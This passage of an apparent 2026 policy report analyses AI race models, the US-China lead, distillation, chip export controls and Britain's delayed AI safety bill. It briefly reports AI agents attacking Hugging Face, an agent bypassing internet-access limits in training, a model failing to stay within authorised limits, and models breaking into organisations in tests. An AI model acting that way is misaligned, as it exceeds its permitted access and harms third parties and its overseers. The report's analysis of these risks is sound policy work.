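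In a race between states, governments' beliefs about the danger matter more than the actual danger. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the government considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, it will build. It would hold back if persuaded that the chance of China building was below 10 per cent.

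Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the same risks and rewards. If only one of them discounted the danger, it would race whatever the other did. The more worried government would then race too, because in their model a country always does better to match a racing rival. This result depends on their assumption that the cost *c* is the same whether one country races or both do, so a second racer adds no risk.

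The RAND report also models countries as choosing repeatedly until one of them builds AGI. If one country breaks an understanding, its rival races from then on. This threat supports caution if careful development brings large benefits in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. As AGI gets closer, less time remains to punish a violation, so the threat becomes a weaker deterrent.

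### *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the best-known model of an AI race. It was a technical report of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and a journal version followed in 2016. In the model, several teams compete to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has an ability between 0 and *µ*, set by chance, and chooses a level of precautions, *s*, between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its ability minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

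A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If *n* teams take the same precautions, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its precautions by a small amount, *ε*, raises that chance by *ε*/*µ*. Winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*. It loses *ε*/*n*, because it has an extra chance *ε* of causing a disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

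*s* = *µ* / (*en*)

or at complete safety if that figure is 1 or more. With *µ* = 1, two fully hostile teams settle on *s* = ½, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Five such teams make it 80 per cent. If the two teams were only half as hostile, they would take full precautions. A higher *µ* also helps, because ability then counts for more and skimping on safety gains a team less.

The table shows how the chance of disaster changes with what the teams know, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with *µ* = 2.

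| | No team knows any ability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more danger. A team's lack of precautions can cause a disaster only if that team wins. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so each has less to lose by skimping on precautions.

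Knowledge of the teams' abilities raises the risk for a different reason. A team that knows it is weak knows it can win only by taking more risk. When everyone's ability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it has to cut its precautions far enough that the runner-up has no reason to undercut it. A leader whose ability is greater by Δ sets its precautions at Δ/*e*, where *e* is the hostility between the teams. Against a fully hostile rival (*e* = 1), a lead of 0.3 gives only a 30 per cent chance that the AI works safely.

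One exception is that more competitors can make the race slightly safer when teams know only their own ability and ability matters a great deal. With *µ* = 4 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks with safety and the best of five is rarely weak. Another is that public knowledge of teams' abilities can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and ability matters little.

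The model only loosely fits frontier AI development in 2026. Its teams choose their precautions once and can't respond to each other, and one of them always builds the AI. Actual frontier developers release several AI models a year and watch their rivals' releases closely.

### Models in which rivals can respond or stop

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop their technology at any time, from a complete stop to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate that is slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm's technology is ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They race if the risk is low enough, but if it is high enough, racing by both is no longer stable, and a firm in front will stop at some point to wait for its rival or for safety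 knowledge to catch up.

In between, both outcomes are stable, and the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do. If the two firms start level with safety knowledge, they do better by advancing only as fast as it does once the risk from racing outweighs the extra growth in profits. If racing would make their profits grow 5 percentage points a year faster, the threshold is a risk equivalent to 5 per cent a year. This assumes that the firms care only about their own profits, and they would slow down sooner if they also cared about others who would suffer in a disaster.

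Fudenberg and Koh also reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information from *Racing to the Precipice*. They find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams can't react, so knowing that a rival is close only encourages them to take risks. Firms that can react may use the same knowledge to check that a rival is holding back. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that firms can react is more realistic, and developers do hide capabilities for a while, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

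Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, examines how much of the speed of frontier AI development comes from competition between companies. In the paper's scenario, three companies go from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served their joint interests, it would take 69 months and carry a 4.1 per cent chance.

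Gan attributes about 65 per cent of that difference in risk to the contest for the commercial prize, and the rest to each company bearing only part of the danger it creates. The contest's share falls to 44 per cent if the racing risk is 25 per cent instead of 75. These figures are not forecasts, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario, and then set the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. The contest's share is therefore whatever the other motives in the model cannot explain.

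In Gan's model, making every company devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, with no limit on speed, lowers the risk only from 75 to 53.6 per cent. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American technology companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model they race as fast as before. Restraint by one company also achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly.

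In the more pessimistic model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), competitors race however large the possible catastrophe is. A catastrophe would hurt a country equally whether it or its rival caused it, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect the choice between moving first and moving second. This reasoning holds if somebody is going to deploy the system anyway, but not if restraint by both sides would prevent the catastrophe, a possibility that Fudenberg and Koh allow for.

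*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* finds that a country may do best to pause alone. In its main example, the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent for a country that races and wins, and zero for a country under a moratorium. But the country under the moratorium can still win the race, which is hard to reconcile with a real halt to development.

In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of players chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. The player who was further ahead at the end won a prize but risked a setback if they had often chosen unsafe development. Falling behind drove players to take more risks, which fits *Racing to the Precipice*, in which weak teams gamble. However, the setback could hit only the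 winner, so the experiment does not show how people behave when their gamble could also ruin everyone else.

### What developers did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. In the earlier version, the company pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

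Anthropic's new condition for pausing resembles the position of the leader in *Racing to the Precipice*, which can take precautions only in proportion to its lead. If every leading developer adopted the same condition while they were close together, none would ever pause. But weakening a written pledge is not the same as dropping a precaution, and nobody can know whether Anthropic would have kept the old pledge once a pause became expensive. The new policy also includes regular risk reports. The change is good evidence that Anthropic considers its rivals when it decides how careful to be, but weaker evidence of how careful it is in practice.

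Six months later, two leading developers paused some of their work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run of that type on hold until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra*. Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

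In September an OpenAI agent bypassed limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

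These cases refute the claim that competition makes it impossible for a company to stop. Both companies paused without waiting for their rivals to agree, even though shelving a model costs revenue. But the pauses followed failures in the companies' own systems, and a developer has commercial reasons to fix such problems even if it cares nothing for the wider danger. An agent that breaks into other businesses exposes its developer to lawsuits and lost customers, and customers have little use for a model that exceeds its instructions. The race models are about risks that fall mostly on other people, and a company that stops to protect its own business might not stop for those risks.

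The August pauses were short, and OpenAI stopped only part of its training. There is also no good evidence that one company's restraint led another to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work that summer, but Anthropic had its own reasons. It had disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

### The dangers of a race between states

Governments can do things in a race that companies can't, including going to war. Katzke and Futerman argue that this makes the case for racing undermine itself. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would let one country overpower every other, perhaps by disabling their nuclear weapons. If China's leaders believed this too, they would have reason to attack American data centres before the United States finished building it. A race could avoid this danger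 only if China did not understand how powerful superintelligence would be, if the project stayed secret, or if China thought it could win, which would mean a close race that the United States might lose.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a government would attack, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it and both countries have nuclear weapons. But they think a race could make war more likely by speeding up military automation, leaving leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and adding to the tension over Taiwan. The risk of a deliberate attack would be greatest if one country's AI systems were visibly improving themselves very fast.

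The same paper treats loss of control as the one danger that older arms races did not have. A race leaves less time to work out how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It draws money and staff away from that work and encourages secrecy, so two countries may have to solve the same safety problem separately. The least cautious competitor may then determine the outcome for everyone. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Computing power is so concentrated that very few of those programmes could train a frontier model today, so far fewer competitors matter.

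Katzke and Futerman argue that winning the race might destroy the American democracy it was meant to protect, because whoever controlled a superintelligence in the United States would have as great an advantage over other Americans as over foreign countries.

### Whether the states are racing

Perhaps only the American government, and not the Chinese, believes the two countries are in a race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, calls the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". American companies have talked of a race. Abiri quotes a submission to the American government on AI policy in which OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030".

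China's public policy puts more weight on using AI than on building the most capable model first. In August 2025 China's cabinet published its "AI Plus" plan, which set targets for the use of AI devices and agents by people and businesses: more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Rendall and colleagues write that neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The American government has also let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a country racing for supremacy would be unlikely to do.

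Chinese developers are pursuing the frontier, as Kimi K3 showed, even though official plans emphasise widespread use. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite a contrary NBC News report from October 2025, *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*. Public plans are also imperfect evidence of what a government wants. China may emphasise widespread use partly because it has too little computing power to expect to lead, and its emphasis could change if it had more chips.

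The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Chinese companies can try to catch up with the frontier even if their government has not set out to reach superintelligence first. Their efforts are enough to support the undercutting argument, but the prospects for mutual restraint depend more on the government's aims, because a government that is not set on winning would give up less by holding back.

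Talk of a race can also help start one. In the version of the two-country example where mutual care is stable, each country is careful only if it thinks the other probably will be. If the American government announces a race, China has a reason to expect that the United States won't be careful, and Rendall and colleagues warn that China may then feel compelled to race too.

There is much less doubt that companies are racing than that countries are, and the race between companies is closer. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader's precautions depend on its distance from the nearest rival, and for the leading American developer that rival is usually another American company. Much of the pressure to cut corners therefore comes from competition among companies that a single government could regulate together.

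## How much a lead allows a country to slow down

A government that regulated all its frontier developers together could reduce the competitive pressure between them, but it would still have to consider developers abroad. The size of its developers' lead determines how long they can slow down without falling behind. If American developers are seven months ahead of Chinese ones, they could spend up to seven months testing and securing their models instead of making them more capable, and the Chinese developers would at most catch up. People who want AI development to slow down and people who don't both assume a lead of about half a year, but they disagree about whether the United States can safely use it up.

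### Amodei's proposal and the replies

Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang's Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026) reports that Amodei said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that companies couldn't slow down because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace.

Eight months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown. One reason was that AI had begun to help build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which he thought had drastically sped up progress since about that summer. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

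Amodei wanted each frontier developer to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and he committed Anthropic to this at once. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with help from governments because some of these agreements might be legally difficult. Finally, democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. He did not ask companies to stop training models. He argued that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He believed that with current models, even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

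In a passage that Qian quotes, he also wrote that if democracies slowed down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would "pull ahead". He therefore wanted the lead to be as large as possible. He urged governments not to sell China advanced chips, to act against smuggling and to prevent unauthorised distillation, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. These measures would also protect Anthropic from cheaper competitors, which is a reason to check his claims about China against other sources.

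Trump, determined to stay ahead of China, rejected the proposal the next day. He said "negative forces" were warning of things that "won't happen", according to the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He accepted that the government could "put guardrails" on AI but gave no details, and he suggested that winning would help to deal with the risks. On that view, the lead is valuable only while the country keeps it, so there is never a good time to use it to slow down.

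In June, David Sacks, who had by then left his post as Trump's AI adviser, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts" (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). He later replied to Amodei's essay that AI companies did not need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). The two remarks are hard to reconcile, because a month lost voluntarily shortens the American lead as much as a month lost to regulation. Sacks may not have expected the companies to slow down voluntarily.

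### The arithmetic of a lead

A simple calculation can illustrate how much a lead allows a country to slow down, though it is not a forecast. Suppose one country is seven months ahead, and let one unit of progress be what either country achieves in a month at its normal pace.

If a leader that is seven months ahead halves its pace and its rival does not slow down, the rival catches up after 14 months. In that time the leader does work that would normally take seven months, so it gains seven months for safety.

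If the rival also drops to three quarters of its normal pace, it closes the gap only half as fast and catches up after 28 months. The leader has then gained 14 months. In general, a leader with a lead of *L* months that works at a share *p* of its normal pace, against a rival working at a share *r*, has

*L* / (*r* − *p*)

months before the rival draws level. The time it gains for safety is that number multiplied by 1 − *p*.

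| Leader's pace | Rival's pace | Months until they are level | Months gained for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Normal | 7 | 7 |
| Half | Normal | 14 | 7 |
| Three quarters | Normal | 28 | 7 |
| Half | Three quarters | 28 | 14 |
| Half | Three fifths | 70 | 35 |

If its rival keeps its normal pace, a country with a seven-month lead can delay its own progress by seven months before the rival catches up, whether it slows down sharply or gently. This is Amodei's limit, and it is less than the year or two he hopes for. It also assumes that the country is willing to use up its whole lead. If it wanted to stay three months ahead, it could delay by only four months.

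The rival's pace can matter more than the exact size of the lead. If the lead were nine months instead of seven, the leader would gain two more months, but if the rival slowed to three quarters of its pace, the leader would gain seven more. Sacks's conclusion that the United States can't spare a month therefore depends heavily on China keeping its pace when the United States slows down.

### How much Chinese developers depend on American ones

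ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that China would slow down too. It compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. The developers can distil American models, adopt proven methods, and wait a few months to buy the same specialised training data at a much lower price.

The main estimate of how much distillation shortens the American lead comes from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. It starts from the advantage leading American developers have in computing power, which is 16 times that of Chinese developers even counting what the latter rent abroad. Based on how computing power has affected capability in the past, the institute estimates that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation lets Chinese developers make up about six and a half of them. ChinaTalk concludes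 that Chinese developers, now six or seven months behind, would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American ones.

These figures support the three-quarters case in the table. Suppose China is seven months behind with copying and would be 14 months behind without it. Copying can bring Chinese models close to American ones but not past them, since there is nothing left to copy once the two are level. If the United States halved its pace, China could therefore overtake it only after 28 months, the same time it would need without copying. Chinese models would make 21 months' worth of progress in that time, which is three quarters of their normal pace.

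The 16-fold advantage in computing power is the weakest part of this estimate. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the advantage at nine to one, and Epoch's totals for the two countries imply about seven to one. The ratios are not strictly comparable, because the highest compares leading developers and the lowest compares whole countries. If every doubling of computing power is worth the same amount of time, a 16-to-one advantage gives a lead of 13 months, nine to one gives about ten, and seven to one gives about nine. With a nine-month lead over an independent China, the United States could work at half pace for 18 months instead of 28.

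Another objection is that Chinese developers get more out of each chip, so computing power is a poor guide to what they could do alone. DeepSeek's work supports this to some extent. ChinaTalk replies that companies with more chips can run more experiments, so they are at least as likely to find such efficiency improvements. American developers can also adopt the Chinese improvements that become public.

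### The evidence on distillation

American companies and politicians have made most of the specific accusations. Anthropic claims that Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Anthropic's model Claude in three months. ChinaTalk describes the campaign as aimed at software engineering and long tasks. Anthropic had earlier attributed about 13 million of 16 million Chinese exchanges to the company MiniMax. According to NDTV, Anthropic also claimed in September that Moonshot had passed nearly 300,000 of its users' requests to Claude and presented the answers as its own.

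A joint investigation by the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on capabilities taken from American models. The committees cited federal investigations into proxy networks and fake accounts, and said that American firms were helping to supply the training data.

The Chinese government dismissed the American accusations as groundless and accused Washington of using a "double standard" to stifle competition. It promised to retaliate against further measures. The accusers have an interest in the matter, since Anthropic competes with these companies and the committees want new penalties. Their figures measure how often Chinese companies used Claude, but not how much that use improved the companies' models. The estimate of six and a half months depends partly on experiments DeepSeek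 published with R1, which are better evidence of the effect but are now old.

American developers have recently made distillation harder by hiding the reasoning their models produce before answering. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this and other defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, although it expects attackers to find ways around them. A model that writes software must still show the user its code and many of its actions, and rivals can learn from both. Resellers in China also offer access to Claude through foreign servers. If the defences work as well as Anthropic suggests, the measured gap should widen during 2027. If it stays at seven months, Chinese developers probably depend on distillation less than the estimate implies.

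### Chips, renting and the rule of November 2026

China's dependence on American chips is easier to establish. About two-thirds of its AI computing power will come from American chips by the end of 2027, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity whose presenter favours slowing down. The American government cleared Nvidia's H200 for sale in January 2026, but Beijing told companies to hold off buying it, to protect China's own chip industry. They instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that are just below the export limits and mostly used for games and design, and smugglers brought in more American chips.

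Chinese companies got more computing power by renting it abroad than through either of the other two channels. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, uses a group of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, but most of the rented computing power is in South-East Asia. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and take it back to China.

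The American government had left this route open for years. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that a 2023 rule banned exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" based in China, but did not explicitly cover renting. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting round the controls this way, according to its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

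Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide a Chinese company with more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the threshold at about 750 H100 chips. That is far too few to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if a data centre later starts renting them to Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, unless the recipient is American.

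The rule took effect on 19 November, but it could not have changed much by early December. Data centres already serving Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule may also be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency had previously advised that renting out computing power was outside its rules, and had supported a bill to extend its authority. The agency now maintains that such renting has been illegal since 2023.

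Enforcing export controls can reduce China's access to AI chips. After Malaysia began requiring permits for AI chip exports, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours. Some of that trade may have moved elsewhere, so Chinese developers probably lost less than 80 per cent of their supply.

### China's own chips

China would still make progress in AI without American chips. If those chips will provide two-thirds of its AI computing power, up to a third will come from elsewhere, mostly from Chinese designers such as Huawei. The government has invested heavily in building the entire supply chain at home, and its reluctance to let companies buy the H200 suggests that it will accept slower progress now in exchange for independence later. Huawei has also offered to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government, which suggests that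 it may have chips to spare.

Huawei's chips depend on foreign parts. Only about 16 per cent of the AI chips it made in 2026 used Chinese-made memory. The rest used stockpiled, smuggled or slower memory. China also cannot buy ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines. 80,000 Hours estimates that American production of AI computing power is about 50 times China's, though this must include chips made in Taiwan for American companies.

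Chinese chipmaking therefore gives little reason to expect China to keep up its full pace of AI development over the next year or two, but it matters more for a longer slowdown. A policy that was safe for 14 months because Huawei lacked memory chips might not be safe for 28 months. Cutting off American chips also gives Chinese companies more reason to buy from Huawei.

### What kind of slowdown

How much of its lead a country loses by slowing down also depends on what its government asks developers to do. One option is to limit the computing power they use for research. By the rule of thumb behind the 13-month estimate, each halving of computing power sets developers back about three months, so American developers could give up half of theirs and keep much of their lead. ChinaTalk considers this encouraging, but by the same rule, the limit would delay dangerous capabilities by only about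 three months.

Another option is for developers to hold finished models back longer for testing. If American companies held each model for six more months, Chinese companies would be able to learn from it about six months later, so the real gap might stay the same. Public comparisons would probably show the gap shrinking at first, and a government under pressure over China might then abandon the policy even though it was working. Holding models back would also not slow recursive self-improvement inside the companies.

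Parrack argues that the United States can slow its research because its more important advantage is in computing power. He estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. On these figures, the American developer could match its rival's speed with less than a third of its own computing power and use the rest for safety, security or serving customers.

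American developers already have more computing power than Chinese developers, but their lead has not grown steadily since 2023. Either extra computing power speeds up research less than Parrack thinks, or Chinese developers cancel the effect by copying. He accepts the second possibility, and warns that the American lead is largely illusory if China can steal models or research secrets. Stealing a finished model's weights would close the whole gap at once, and calculations about the pace of research would no longer apply. Parrack therefore wants companies to use part of any slowdown to protect themselves against foreign spies.

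### Whether any lead would be large enough

In December 2026 Qian argued that the United States might never consider its lead large enough to slow down. When she visited Washington, several people told her that stricter export controls and measures against distillation would put the country further ahead and make them more comfortable with pacing. She asked how far ahead was far enough, but nobody had a clear answer, and she concluded that the implicit one was "the larger, the better".

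She attributes this mainly to fear, and argues that most of the other Chinese strengths people point to would make little difference during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but extra electricity can't replace the advanced chips it lacks. Chinese researchers are numerous and talented, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China's supposed advantage in data is also small, because developers in both countries train largely on the same, mostly Western internet.

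Her case is uneven. She argues that China has less electricity per person than the United States, but that is a poor guide to how much it could supply to data centres. The figure for researchers counts those who had already moved to the United States but not those who never left China. But her argument about chips is strong, and enough to answer the claim about electricity.

Defenders of caution can reply that tests of AI models don't measure how well a country uses AI. A country might fall behind in models and still gain more from AI if its factories, armed forces and businesses used it better. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) makes a related point against Amodei, asking why a small advantage in models should decide a contest that also depends on manufacturing, energy and alliances. These arguments are a good reason not to treat the lead in models as a measure of national power.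 They don't justify refusing to slow down, because if models matter less than factories, losing a few months in models would do less harm than Sacks fears.

The tests might also understate what Chinese models can do, although the known errors mostly overstate it, since Chinese models have tended to do worse on tests their developers could not prepare for. Cybersecurity is the most plausible exception. The House committees claim that it is no longer safe to assume a six-month gap there. They cite an American developer's report from September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which had appeared five months earlier. Even if that is right, a gap of five months instead of six hardly changes how long the United States could slow down, but it does give defenders less time to prepare before each new American model's abilities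 become freely available.

A government that can't name a sufficient lead isn't necessarily acting out of fear. Estimates of the gap are uncertain by several months, so it might reasonably want a reserve in case China is closer than it looks. But it could still say how large a reserve it wants. Trump has said that he wants to keep the lead, and Sacks has said that every month counts, but neither statement indicates that they would slow down with a lead of 12 months, or of 24.

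### Whether widening the lead buys safety

A wider lead improves safety only if someone uses it to slow down, and the methods of widening it have quite different effects. Qian notes that the usual proposals include speeding up American AI development, even through recursive self-improvement. That would bring on the danger that Amodei wants time to prevent. A country that hurried for a year to gain three months on China would reach the dangerous stage sooner, with less safety research done, and would still have to decide to stop.

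Blocking distillation does not speed up American development, and it may gain less time than its supporters expect. In the earlier example, China was seven months behind with copying and would be 14 months behind without it. If the United States blocked all copying and waited for the gap to reach 14 months, it could then slow to half pace for 28 months. It could also slow to half pace for 28 months without blocking anything, because a slowdown leaves Chinese developers with less to copy. Blocking would still keep Chinese models further behind in the meantime, which would help defenders against cyberattacks.

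Chip controls are more useful for this purpose because they limit what Chinese developers can do on their own. By the same rule of thumb, halving China's computing power would give the United States about three more months. The November rule could have that large an effect only if Chinese developers rent a very large share of the computing power they use for research and can't replace it.

China would respond to such measures. It can restrict exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution points out in a syndicated report carried by NDTV that the American AI industry also relies on Chinese components for its data centres. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, which described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to preserve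 Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology. If China's leaders believe that the United States wants a permanent lead, they have more reason to spend heavily on catching up and less reason to slow down when the United States does. Bauschard criticises Amodei for not considering how China would react to the overwhelming advantage he wants.

Amodei has since tried to tie the lead to a commitment to use it to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, along with requirements for testing and outside evaluators. He still wanted to keep the export controls. A legal speed limit would at least stop companies from using a wider lead to go faster, but he gave no figure for a sufficient lead in the passages where he set out the plan. Parrack comes closer to giving one.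 He suggests that the United States could set its spending on AI research at, for example, twice China's and use the rest of its computing power for safety and security. American developers would then have a limit they could reach today, without waiting for the lead to grow.

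## Governments that held back safety rules

Governments of countries without frontier developers have no lead to protect, so they hold back safety rules for other reasons. Britain, the European Union, Canada and Australia all planned binding rules for AI, and all later delayed or dropped some of them. Critics often blame the United States. The US government can threaten tariffs, but American dominance can also hold other governments back without any threat. A government may fear that American companies will invest elsewhere, doubt that a national law can have much effect on models built in California, or want to free its own companies to catch up. These differences matter because a trade agreement might end the threats but would not make a country's own developers competitive.

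### Britain's promise of binding rules

The Labour Party won the British election of July 2024 on a manifesto that promised binding regulation for companies developing the most powerful AI models. In its first King's Speech, the address that lists a British government's planned laws, the new government said more cautiously that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", and gave no date. A draft bill was due at the end of 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*, but none appeared.

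In November 2023, frontier developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. The UK's AI safety bill was mainly meant to make that voluntary agreement legally binding (Jackson, 2025, *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*). In November 2024, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would bring in the legislation within a year. Mandatory testing can delay a release, but companies already keeping to the agreement would have had little new to do.

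In February 2025, anonymous Labour sources told the Guardian that ministers would not publish Britain's AI bill before the summer because they wanted to please the Trump administration. The newspaper also reported a fear that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. That month the government refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration and renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

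Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the House of Commons technology committee, said her committee had asked the science minister, Patrick Vallance, about the missing bill. It wanted to know whether the government was responding to Vance and Elon Musk's criticism of European regulation. The technology department's reply to the Guardian, which Jackson quotes, did not mention the United States. The department said it was still refining proposals that would "incentivise innovation and investment", and it promised a public consultation.

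The evidence for American influence at this stage consists of anonymous sources, a committee chair's suspicion and suggestive timing. The official reply does little to rule out that influence, because a government delaying a law to please Washington would be unlikely to admit it.

### The domestic explanation

Critch and Luke, researchers at the University of Manchester, reject the American explanation. In *The UK in the AI regulation debate*, published by Queen Mary University of London, they argue that British policy has swung between promoting growth and reducing risk since 2017. Theresa May's government treated AI as a source of growth. The emphasis moved towards risk under Boris Johnson and Rishi Sunak, culminating in the Bletchley summit, and returned to growth under Keir Starmer's Labour government.

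Some argue that British ministers would have wanted to delay the AI bill whoever was in the White House, as part of a wider campaign against regulation. The main evidence for this view is the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, which described light regulation as a strength and advised Britain to preserve its advantage over more heavily regulated countries. The plan came out a week before Trump's inauguration, but Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, had commissioned it months earlier. The government was also loosening planning rules and telling regulators of all kinds to support growth. It forced out the chair of the competition authority and replaced him with Doug Gurr, who had close ties to the technology industry.

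This is good evidence that the government had its own reasons, but the wish for growth does not by itself explain the timing. Labour already wanted growth in July 2024, when it promised the bill, and in November, when Kyle said it would come within a year. Ministers became less willing to legislate over the following three months. Disappointing economic forecasts could explain the change, as Critch and Luke suggest, but so could Trump's return to office.

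The article makes a good case that Trump was not the only reason Britain held back. According to the article, ministers were keenly aware that AI companies' leaders would be less likely to invest in Britain if it regulated models more prescriptively. But most of those leaders run American companies, so a British government that fears losing investment from Google or OpenAI is still responding to American dominance.

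Nobody has shown that the bill would have cost Britain much investment. Jackson cites a Microsoft report that estimated a five-year delay in rolling out AI could cost the country more than £150 billion. Microsoft sells AI services, so it has an interest in a large figure. The estimate also covers the use of AI throughout the economy, whereas the bill was mainly about testing a few companies' models.

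### From a delayed bill to a different policy

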